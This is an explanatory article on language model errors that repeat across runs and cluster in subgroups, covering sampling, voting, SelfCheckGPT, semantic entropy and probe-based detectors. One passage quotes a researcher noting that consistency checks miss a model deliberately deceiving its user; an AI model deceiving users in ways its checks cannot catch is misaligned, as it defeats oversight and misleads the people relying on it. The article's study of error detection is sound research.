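# Finding language model errors that are stable across runs and confined to one kind of input

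## Stable errors, subgroups and the terms used to describe them

A large language model, a program that generates text one small piece at a time, may give different answers when asked the same question several times. A stable error is a wrong answer that the model repeats in all or nearly all attempts. Such errors can be concentrated in questions that share some property, while the model does well on everything else.

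Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, where OpenAI's GPT-5 wrongly answered two questions about north and south. When asked whether London or Montreal is further north, it answered "Montreal", but London is at 51°30′ north and Montreal at 45°30′, according to Brilliant Maps' *Counterintuitive Comparison Of Relative Population Latitudes Of US, Canada & Europe*. When asked whether a person moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south, it answered "South", although Paris is slightly further north. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 may tend to answer as if cold places were northern ones.

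Zhang and colleagues report only one answer to each question, so their examples don't show whether GPT-5 would repeat the mistake. Fulman, Memduhoğlu and Zipf (2024) had earlier tested repetition on similar questions in *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models*. They wrote 14 questions about the compass direction from one city to another and asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-2 each question ten times, resetting the model every time. No model was ever right about Rome and Philadelphia or about Monaco and Chicago, but all three were right every time about Lisbon and New York. People often picture Europe and the United States as being at the same latitude, which makes southern Europe seem further south than the northern states. That picture gives the wrong answer for Rome and Monaco but happens to give the right one for Lisbon.

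The ten wrong answers were probably the same wrong answer, for the most part. The questions allow only four replies (northeast, northwest, southeast, southwest), and on nearly all the questions where the researchers expected this kind of mistake, most wrong replies had the nearest main direction right. If the correct answer is northwest, for example, a wrong reply that correctly includes "west" must be southwest. All three models are now long out of date, but the design is still a clear way to expose a stable error.

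### Why answers differ between runs

A run is one generation of an answer by a model to a given input. Runs differ mainly because of sampling. At each step the model computes a score for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws the next token at random according to them. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the standard formula. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

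$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model can answer only "Montreal" or "London", and the score of "Montreal" is higher by 2. The model answers "Montreal" in 88% of runs at temperature 1 and in 98% at temperature 0.5. If the gap is 8, "London" appears about once in 3,000 runs even at temperature 1. Sampling picks answers according to the probabilities the model assigns, so it almost never produces a correct answer whose probability is close to zero.

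Runs can differ even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions, so one user's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

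Some models do not let the user choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 is one of them. In the paper's experiment, which was repeated three times, GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 software requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases was the same every time for only 33 of the 43 requirements, which shows that an average can be steady while results on individual inputs vary.

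Answers can also repeat because of response caching, in which a system stores an answer and returns the copy when the same question arrives again. Many systems do this, and it makes answers look perfectly stable even though the model ran only once. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) lists response caching as a threat to validity.

### Repeated answers and right answers

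Testers decide whether an output is wrong by comparing it with a reference answer, which they take as correct. The reference answer may come from an expert, a database or a set of exam questions, and it can be faulty or too narrow. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the reference answer is 1998, the year a television service started, but the model sometimes gives the full date. Whether those two answers match is a matter of judgement.

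Scoring can go wrong even when the correct answer is not in dispute. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, studied a question that had circulated online. A user who wants to wash a car and lives 100 meters from the car wash asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Jo's first scoring program searched for the words "walk" and "drive" and marked every response that discussed both as ambiguous. It reported no correct answers for any version of the prompt, including one that scored 20 out of 20 after Jo replaced the program. With the better scorer, there was still a stable error when the prompt contained only the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, never recommended driving in 20 runs at temperature 0.7.

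Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, turn this into an exact test. They take the model's answer to question $i$ at temperature 0, written $r_i^g$, and draw $k$ further answers at a higher temperature. The answer is a "self-consistent error", their name for a stable error, if it is wrong by the reference answer and

$$r_{i,1}^s \equiv r_{i,2}^s \equiv \cdots \equiv r_{i,k}^s \equiv r_i^g$$

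where $\equiv$ stands for "means the same as". A separate program decides that by checking whether each answer implies the other. Tan and colleagues use 15 further answers at temperature 0.5, and they class every other error as "inconsistent". The rule is strict. A wrong answer that comes up in 95% of runs would survive 15 draws less than half the time, so some of the errors on the inconsistent side are very nearly stable. The looser wording "all or nearly all runs" takes them in. An unstable error, by contrast, is a wrong answer that changes or disappears when the model runs again on the same input.

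Repetition and correctness correspond to the older ideas of reliability and validity in measurement theory. An instrument is reliable if it gives the same reading when a measurement is repeated, and valid if the reading is right. Bathroom scales that always show three kilos too many are reliable but not valid.

Language models that grade other models' work can give repeatable verdicts that are still biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 such "judges", whose task is to pick the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts. But when it saw each pair in both orders, the answer in one of the two positions won about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, was about as repeatable, at 0.977, and far less biased, at about 54%. Nobody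 could have known from the repeatability scores alone which judge to trust. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable and as biased as possible.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that a judge's steadiness when nothing relevant has changed is independent of its responsiveness when something relevant has. Among judges that scored at least 0.90 for steadiness, the paper reports 0.945 for steadiness and 0.319 for responsiveness.

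A consistency check is any test that compares a model's outputs with one another and uses no reference answer. It measures reliability. It may also provide evidence about validity, depending on the kind of error the model makes.

### Across runs and across inputs

Whether an error repeats when the same input is run again does not determine whether it recurs on other inputs of the same kind, or vice versa. All four combinations occur.

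| | Recurs across inputs of one kind | Found on a single input |
|---|---|---|
| **Repeats across runs** | Directions across the Atlantic: three models wrong in all ten runs on both Rome–Philadelphia and Monaco–Chicago (Fulman and colleagues) | Direction from Quito to New York: GPT-4 wrong in all ten runs, but right every time on six comparable questions (Fulman and colleagues) |
| **Changes between runs** | Facts about little-known people: many of GPT-4's false claims change when it answers again (Farquhar and colleagues) | Target of the cancer drug sotorasib: a model names the right protein variant in some runs and a wrong one in others (Farquhar and colleagues) |

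The Quito error is isolated only among the questions that Fulman and colleagues asked. The six comparable questions were those on which they expected no distortion from mental maps, and none paired a place in South America with one in North America. More questions pairing the two continents might have shown that the error was part of a pattern.

The evidence on little-known people is indirect. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little else about them online. They labelled 150 factual claims from the biographies true or false by hand. They then asked GPT-4 questions that each claim would answer and measured how much its answers differed in meaning, a quantity called semantic entropy. Semantic entropy identified the false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true, which suggests that many of the false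 claims were unstable.

Studies often cover either repeated runs or varied inputs, but not both. Jo ran one car-wash question many times. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 items of that type. Each item asks for a plan that cannot work and includes numbers that invite a calculation. In one, someone carries water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided the trap in 54.8% of items, and eight of the models did so in fewer than 30%. Wu and colleagues deliberately kept items that had made a model fail, so these rates don't show how often models fail in everyday use. They do show that the same kind of mistake recurs across many different inputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not among the 12 models, so the two studies' results cannot simply be combined.

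A subgroup is a class of inputs that share a property, such as a topic, a language, a format or the kind of person described. A slice is a subgroup that an explicit rule or an algorithm picks out, so its error rate can be computed. For example, "questions that compare the latitude of a European and a North American city" is a slice. Zhang and colleagues, who study how to find such groups with little human labelling, call a slice with many errors an "error slice".

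A systematic error is a set of stable errors that recur across the inputs of a subgroup. Other authors use the term more loosely or define it by cause. In *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development*, which discusses software that extracts facts from medical records, Patterson, South and colleagues (2026) call errors systematic when every instance has the same cause, such as a term missing from a dictionary. Their definition is useful in practice because one repair then fixes many failures. With a language model, however, the cause is usually unknown, and a tester can observe only that the errors repeat and that the affected inputs share a property.

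### An example with 1,000 inputs

In an invented test set of 1,000 inputs, 950 are of a common kind and 50 are of a rare kind. On each common input, the model has a 2% chance of answering wrongly in any run, so its errors there vary from run to run. It answers 30 of the rare inputs wrongly, in the same way in every run, and the other 20 correctly in every run.

Overall accuracy is 95.1%, but the error rate on the rare kind of question is 60%. A user who asked only questions of that kind would get more wrong answers than right ones, and asking again would not help.

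### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Researchers who study model errors often use the word "confabulation", but with nearly opposite meanings. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random draws. They explicitly exclude answers that are consistently wrong because the training data contained a common misconception.

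In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (October 2026) take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings, taking care to add no new information. If any version gets the correct answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never says that it is unsure, they call the error a "confabulation", after the medical term for the false accounts that patients with brain damage give where a memory is missing. Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

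The sotorasib error is thus a confabulation under Farquhar and colleagues' definition. Under Kim and colleagues' definitions it is a semantic illusion, because some runs give the right answer. The car-wash error is not a confabulation under either definition. It is too stable for Farquhar and colleagues' definition and too easy to correct for Kim and colleagues', since the model recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs when Jo instructed it to write down the situation and the task before answering. The two definitions overlap in one case, an answer that is wrong on every attempt and in a different way each time.

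The label in the 2026 paper also depends on how many wordings the testers try. Each extra wording gives the model another chance to answer correctly, so further testing can change the label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but not the other way around.

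## What repeated sampling measures and what it cannot show

Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can still ask a model 15 times and count how often the replies agree. Three well-known methods are based on this idea. They differ in what they compare and how they score it, but all of them rely on repeated runs on one input.

### Majority voting

Majority voting takes the most common answer over several runs as the final one. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it under the name "self-consistency". They first show the model a few worked examples, so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. They then run it $m$ times with sampling on, use a small program to extract the final answer $a_i$ from each text, and ignore the reasoning. The winning answer is

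$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if run $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 if it did not. The share of runs that gave the winning answer is the agreement score.

"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" gives an example in which a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to work out the distance between the stops. PaLM-540B, a Google model, answered 40 when it always took the most probable token, because its solution left out the last 15 miles. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. Choosing the most common answer from 40 runs per question raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%.

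The method relies on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning tend to end in the same answer, while faulty ones tend to end in different answers. On GSM8K, agreement correlated closely with accuracy, and Wang and colleagues suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model has low confidence.

### SelfCheckGPT

Voting requires short answers that a program can match. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied the same idea to whole passages. After the words "Lionel Messi is a", a model will probably give "footballer" a high probability because its training data mention Messi often. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so passages from different runs are likely to contradict one another.

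Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write a passage about a person at temperature 0, then 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1. They compared every sentence of the first passage with each of the 20 others. In the most accurate version, a second language model reads one sampled passage and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. If $x_i^n$ is the result for sentence $i$ and sample $n$, the score is the average over the $N$ samples:

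$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

A sentence scores 0.15 if 17 of the 20 passages support it and three do not. Another version, which needs less computation, uses a smaller program to estimate the probability that each passage contradicts the sentence, then averages those probabilities.

### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread. When it is computed over the exact wording of answers, "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as disagreement, so Farquhar and colleagues group answers by meaning before computing entropy. They sample ten answers at temperature 1 and group two together if each implies the other in the context of the question. They tried several programs to judge this and chose GPT-3.5, whose judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

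Each group $c$ then gets a probability $p_c$. Where the model's token probabilities are available, $p_c$ comes from adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group. Otherwise it is simply the share of answers that fell into the group, which worked about as well. The semantic entropy of input $x$ is

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If all 15 answers mean the same thing, there is one group with $p_c = 1$, and the entropy is 0 because $\ln 1 = 0$. If the answers split into groups of 9, 4 and 2, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.27 and 0.13, and the three entropy terms are 0.31, 0.35 and 0.27, which add up to 0.93. Fifteen answers with 15 different meanings would give 2.71, the highest possible value for that many runs. The agreement scores for the three cases are 1, 0.6 and 0.07.

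### The case for these checks

None of the three methods needs reference answers, so a tester can use them on questions that nobody has answered yet. The versions that count answers or compare texts work with any model that returns text. Detectors trained on labelled errors can do less well when the questions change. Farquhar and colleagues trained one to predict wrong answers from a model's internal activity, and it did worse on questions from a different set than the one used in training.

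The checks also work well on the errors they were designed for. AUROC, a common measure of detectors, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen error as more suspect than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing scores 0.5. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while the three alternatives scored between 0.687 and 0.698. This test was harder than the one semantic entropy was designed for, because it counted every wrong answer, including the consistent ones that the method isn't meant to find. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that unstable errors made up a large part of all errors. Their evidence came from LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models, which are now old.

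Repeated sampling also doesn't require much computing. In a blog post on their method, Farquhar and colleagues recommend about five samples and estimate that the whole procedure takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer.

How well this works depends on how much a model's wrong answers vary, which can change even when the model's weights stay the same. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, each with its written reasoning switched on and off. Althoubi ran each version eight times on every problem in five benchmarks and estimated the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. Reasoning raised this probability in all ten comparisons. For the larger model, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The difference remained when Althoubi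 looked only at problems that the model got wrong at least twice with reasoning and at least twice without it.

The models also got fewer problems wrong with reasoning, so voting didn't become less useful overall. On MATH-500, voting removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. But when a reasoning model does make an error, its samples are more likely to agree on the wrong answer.

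### Why agreement cannot establish that an answer is right

Let $p_x$ be the probability distribution over the model's answers to input $x$ in a single run. Each run is a draw from $p_x$, and a consistency check computes its score from those draws. An unlimited number of runs would reveal $p_x$ exactly, but would not show which answer is true. If two inputs have the same answer distribution but different true answers, the check has the same chance of giving any particular score on both, even when the model is right on one and wrong on the other.

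*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes two questions, one on a subject that the model's training covered well and one on a subject that it barely touched. The model answers each question five times, and all five answers to each question share one meaning. Semantic entropy is 0 for both, although the model is right about the first and wrong about the second. The compass questions that Fulman and colleagues asked are close to a real case. If a model's ten wrong replies about Rome and Philadelphia were identical, they had an agreement score of 1, the same as its ten right replies about Lisbon and New York.

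Ma and colleagues also tested semantic entropy only on questions where all the sampled answers had the same meaning. Its AUROC was exactly 0.5 with both models and both sets of questions, because semantic entropy is always 0 in such cases and so cannot rank one answer above another.

Wang and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers correlates with correctness on GSM8K. But this link depends on the model and the set of questions. Testers can establish it only with reference answers, and it may not hold for a subgroup they never examined. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that it nearly disappears on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The average semantic entropy there was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, a difference too small to be of much use (AUROC 0.58).

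A second objection is that the program comparing the answers might add information of its own. SelfCheckGPT instructs a second language model to judge whether a sampled passage supports a sentence. That model might reply "no" to a false sentence that the passage supports, because its training data contradicts the sentence. The score would then contain some information from outside the first model's answers, but only because the second model had not followed its instructions.

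Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem either. It flattens the distribution whether the most likely answer is right or wrong, so a highly probable wrong answer will still recur as often as an equally probable right one.

In the University of Oxford's *Major research into ‘hallucinating’ generative models advances reliability of artificial intelligence*, Sebastian Farquhar, one of the developers of semantic entropy, says: "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." Farquhar adds that the most dangerous failures occur when a system is "confident and systematic". The blog post lists three kinds of failure that the method misses: a model may have learned wrong facts or a wrong way of reasoning, its training may not carry over to a new setting, or it may be deliberately deceiving the user. On this account, low semantic entropy makes a careless error unlikely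 but does not rule out these other failures.

### Voting when the most common answer is wrong

With a consistency score, the worst outcome is a missing warning. Voting can lower the chance of a right answer. Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, analyse this through the vote margin. If $y$ is the true answer to $x$, the margin is the probability of $y$ minus the probability of the most likely wrong answer:

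$$\Delta_x = p_x(y) - \max_{a \neq y} p_x(a)$$

Li and Long prove that as the number of runs grows, the chance that the vote is wrong approaches 0 exponentially fast when the margin is positive and 1 exponentially fast when it is negative. Suppose a model choosing between two answers is right 40% of the time. A vote over 15 runs is then right 21% of the time, and a vote over 101 runs about 2% of the time.

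Li and Long ran OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini nine times on each MATH-500 problem, and a wrong answer got more votes than the right one on 28.4% of the problems. The right answer appeared at least once but was outvoted on 6.6% of all problems, and it never appeared on the remaining 21.8%. Not all of the errors in the 28.4% are stable, since a wrong answer can win with three votes out of nine. Li and Long also capped each solution at 1,024 tokens, so some failures may come from solutions that were cut off.

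*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) calls the loss from voting "backfire" and measures it as the accuracy of a vote over 64 runs minus the expected accuracy of one run. It also tests whether either of two signals from a few runs can show in advance which problems are better left without a vote. Neither signal could prevent backfire on hard science questions with models from two families. The argument from the answer distribution gives a reason to expect this, since a few runs can show which answer is likely to win the vote but not whether that answer is correct.

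Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the share of problems with at least one correct run "coverage" and distinguish it from "selection", which means choosing one answer to return. Coverage keeps rising with the number of runs, but a system can benefit from it only if something can recognise the right answer, such as a test suite for a program or a proof checker for a theorem. Otherwise the system must select by frequency or by a learned score, and the accuracy of voting cannot exceed the share of problems on which the most common answer is right.

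### Information from outside the answer distribution

Distinguishing two cases with the same answer distribution requires other information, some of which is available inside the model. The formula that turns token scores into probabilities depends only on the differences between scores, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 get the same probabilities as two with scores of 12 and 10. Sampling therefore cannot recover the general level of the scores. Ma and colleagues argue that a high level indicates that training covered the subject well, and they measure it by averaging the raw scores of the tokens in each answer. On the questions where semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.5, their measure reached between 0.59 and 0.67. This is better than chance, but the measure would still misjudge many stable errors.

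A signal from outside the answer distribution also may not help. Althoubi tested seven ways of weighting votes by signs of confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting. Within the same model, a high probability for the answer's tokens predicted a right answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with reasoning on.

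Information about the world is a more dependable check than repeated samples. Manakul and colleagues repeated their test, replacing the 20 sampled passages with the opening paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. The correlation between whole-passage scores and human ratings rose from 0.78 to 0.86. For individual sentences, the article hardly improved the detection of false sentences in general, which made up 73% of the test. It helped much more with finding entirely invented sentences in passages that were only partly invented, raising the accuracy score from 53 to 65 out of 100.

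### What more runs can and cannot reduce

Repeated sampling is also a common way to make test results more precise, and the same limit appears there in numerical form. Let $e(x)$ be the probability that the model answers input $x$ wrongly in one run. Pick an input at random, run the model once, and record 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The variance of that result has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[e(x)(1-e(x))\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big[e(x)\big]$$

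*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction variance, which comes from differences between runs on the same input, from data variance, which comes from differences between inputs. If a tester runs each input $k$ times and averages the results, the prediction variance is divided by $k$ and the data variance stays the same.

A stable error has $e(x) = 1$, so $e(x)(1-e(x)) = 0$ and it adds nothing to the first part. An answer that is always right also adds nothing. Stable errors contribute only to the second part, and computing that part requires reference answers to determine $e(x)$.

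In the earlier example with 1,000 inputs, only the common inputs contribute to the first part of the variance, which is $0.95 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 0.0186$. The second part is 0.0280. Of this, 0.0160 comes from the difference between the average error rates of the two kinds, 2% and 60%, and 0.0120 comes from differences within the rare kind, where some inputs always fail and others never do. Using fifteen runs per input reduces the first part to 0.0012 but does not change the second.

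Bay and Yearick express the same limit as an effective number of samples. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same input, then $n$ runs are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and never more than $1/\rho$. In the example $\rho$ is $0.0280 / 0.0466$, or 0.60. For estimating the model's overall accuracy, 15 runs on every input are worth only 1.6 times as much as a single run on each, and no number of runs is worth more than 1.7 times as much. A tester who can afford more runs would usually learn more by spending them on new inputs. How many inputs a single subgroup needs is a separate calculation.

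When Sida Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions from real tests, the variance between runs was typically larger than the variance between questions, and averaging over runs made the comparisons much more precise. Stable errors could still have been common, because if both models get a question wrong every time, the difference between their scores on it is zero and the shared error doesn't show up in the comparison.

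### Fifteen runs on the 1,000 inputs

Suppose a tester now runs all 1,000 inputs 15 times, takes a majority vote on each, and flags every input whose answers were not all the same. The chance that a common input gets 15 right answers in a row is $0.98^{15}$, or 74%, so about 248 of the 950 common inputs will show some disagreement. The majority answer on a common input would be wrong only if at least eight of the 15 runs were wrong, which practically never happens with a 2% chance of error per run.

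| Inputs | Number | Flagged for disagreement | Wrong after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 950 | about 248 | 0 |
| Rare, always answered wrongly | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Rare, always answered correctly | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Voting raises accuracy from 95.1% to 97.0% without using reference answers. The 30 remaining errors are all in the rare kind of input, where the error rate is still 60%. None of them is flagged, and disagreement has an AUROC of 0.37 as a detector of errors in the voted answers, which is worse than guessing. A reviewer with time to check 248 answers by hand would find about seven of the errors by picking answers at random, and none by checking flagged ones.

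The example is extreme because its errors are either rare accidents or completely stable. Many real errors lie in between, and 15 runs aren't always enough to distinguish them from stable ones. If the model had a probability $q$ of giving some other answer in each run, the chance of seeing 15 identical answers would be $(1-q)^{15}$. That chance stays above 5% until $q$ reaches 18%, so 15 identical answers are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a model that would answer differently in up to 18% of runs. Lowering this upper limit on $q$ below 5% takes 59 identical answers, and lowering it below 1% takes 299.

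## How often models repeat the same wrong answer

Tan and colleagues counted stable errors in real models, whereas the 30 in the example with 1,000 inputs are invented. They applied their 15-run rule to nine models released in 2024: five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, from 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from two collections, SciQ (science exam questions) and TriviaQA (trivia). Llama 3.1 70B graded the answers against reference answers, and the researchers disagreed with one of the 300 grades they checked by hand.

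Larger models made far fewer unstable errors than smaller ones, but about as many stable errors or slightly more. So as models in these families grow, repeated sampling misses a larger share of their remaining errors.

A total that stays the same across model sizes can hide changes on individual questions. A larger model may have learned the right answer to some questions that the smaller one always got wrong, and settled on a single wrong answer to others where the smaller one's answers varied. Tan and colleagues compare totals, which don't show whether models of different sizes keep getting the same questions wrong.

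The count also depends on the temperature. In the earlier example of a model choosing between "Montreal" and "London", all 15 runs would give the preferred answer 15% of the time at temperature 1, but 76% of the time at 0.5. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so some of their stable errors would probably vary between runs at temperature 1.

### Which detectors still work

Tan and colleagues then tested how well existing methods detect stable and unstable errors, using Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model from 2024. For each model and dataset, they built one test set whose wrong answers were all stable errors and another whose wrong answers were all unstable. Both sets had the same number of wrong answers and the same number of right ones, so neither gave a detector more examples to learn from.

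Two of the methods use the model's own probabilities. One averages the log-probabilities of the tokens in the answer. The other shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability the model gives to "true". A third method, the probe, is a small neural network trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Its input is the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally as it processes the last token of the answer. The ranges below cover all four models and both datasets.

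| Method | AUROC on unstable errors | AUROC on stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained and tested on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe, trained on one dataset and tested on the other | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
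| Cross-model probe, same dataset | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |
| Cross-model probe, other dataset | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy had little chance of detecting the stable errors, because Tan and colleagues had selected errors that showed no disagreement between runs. It often scores below 0.5 because some correct answers vary between runs and so look more likely to be wrong than the stable errors do.

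The drop in the other methods is more informative because none of them compares samples. When a model repeats a wrong answer, it tends to give that answer a high probability and to label it true when prompted. Its hidden states can still be used to tell many stable errors from right answers, but less reliably than unstable ones. The same-dataset probe's AUROC falls by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.42 for semantic entropy.

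The cross-model probe adds a second model, the verifier. The verifier reads the question and the first model's answer, and a second probe, trained in the same way, scores the verifier's hidden state. If $s^M$ is the score from the first model's probe and $s^V$ the score from the verifier's, the final score is

$$s = (1-\lambda)\, s^M + \lambda\, s^V$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight that worked best on separate validation questions. The verifier only has to read the answer once and doesn't generate anything, so the method needs much less computing than sampling ten or 20 answers from each model. On stable errors it raised the AUROC by an average of 0.06 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and by 0.08 when they did not.

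Tan and colleagues tested four verifiers on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to SciQ questions. The model's own probe scored 0.825 on stable errors. Two verifiers with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.836 and 0.845, while Qwen2.5 72B raised it to 0.869 and Llama 3.1 70B to 0.879. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best $\lambda$ was 1, so the 7B model's hidden states added nothing. Part of the gain from a large verifier may therefore come from its greater knowledge.

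The idea of using a second model came from comparing errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a stable error. This comparison covers one pair of models, and Llama is five times the size of Qwen, so it would probably have avoided many of the errors anyway. Two models of similar ability could share more errors.

### Agreement on difficult exam questions

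Trivia and school science are easy for current models. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, used harder questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. For an assignment in a graduate computer science course, 53 students each ran models from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 family, released in April 2025, 50 times per question at temperature 1. Together they collected 265,000 samples on 394 questions.

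Ding computed the rank correlation between the agreement score and whether the most common answer was right, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two always rise together. The correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 across 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, so higher agreement was only loosely associated with more right answers.

On GPQA, the link between agreement and correctness was weakest for the largest model, gpt-4.1. At least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of the results, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those. The smaller gpt-4.1-mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of the results, and the shared answer was wrong in 36% of those. The larger model was no more accurate overall (48% against 52%). By these figures, about seven in ten of gpt-4.1's wrong majority answers had at least 80% agreement, compared with fewer than half of gpt-4.1-mini's.

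Agreement of 80% is a much looser standard than Tan and colleagues' rule. An answer with a probability of 80% would come up in 15 consecutive runs only about 4% of the time. Ding's figures therefore include many errors that would count as unstable under the stricter test.

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports similar results for two small models from 2024, each run 64 times on every GPQA Diamond question. On the questions where a model's answers agreed most across runs, its most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5 7B and 28.6% for Llama 3 8B. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

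Because several students ran the same questions, Ding could also check whether an error recurred with another student's prompt. Ding called a result confidently wrong if at least 80% of the samples agreed and no more than 30% were right. For gpt-4.1, half of the GPQA questions met this standard for at least one student, and 28% met it for every student who ran them. On two questions whose listed answer was B, every student's majority answer was C, across different models and prompts. But an average of only 2.5 students ran each question under each condition, so "every student" often means two or three people. On AIME, where hundreds of wrong answers are possible, the model's wrong answers were often scattered.

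### Answers that depend on the order of the options

A model that repeatedly picks C may be responding to the letter instead of the content. Ding tested this on 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, by running gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini with the options in their original order and in two random orders. The majority choice had the same content in all three orders for only 56% of the questions with gpt-4.1 and 35% with gpt-4.1-mini. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was there, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

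Accuracy also fell after the reordering, from 50% to 29% for gpt-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for gpt-4.1. A bias against option D does not easily explain this, because the correct answers were originally spread evenly over the four letters. With only 48 questions, the fall could be partly chance. It is clearer that many answers that looked stable over 50 runs were stable only for one arrangement of the options.

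### How far the exam results can be trusted

The students wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and didn't record which exact version of each model they used or when. Ding therefore repeated part of the comparison in May 2026 with recorded versions from April 2025, running each model 20 times on 48 questions. Agreement was again higher for gpt-4.1 (0.89) than for gpt-4.1-mini (0.82), and both were right on 48% of the questions.

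Ding also ran three Anthropic models released between late 2025 and the first half of 2026, ten times per question on the same 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, gave the same answer in at least eight of the ten runs on 88% of the questions. It was wrong on 36% of those questions. The corresponding error rates were 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Overall accuracy was 58% for Opus and 63% for Sonnet, a difference of only about two questions out of 48.

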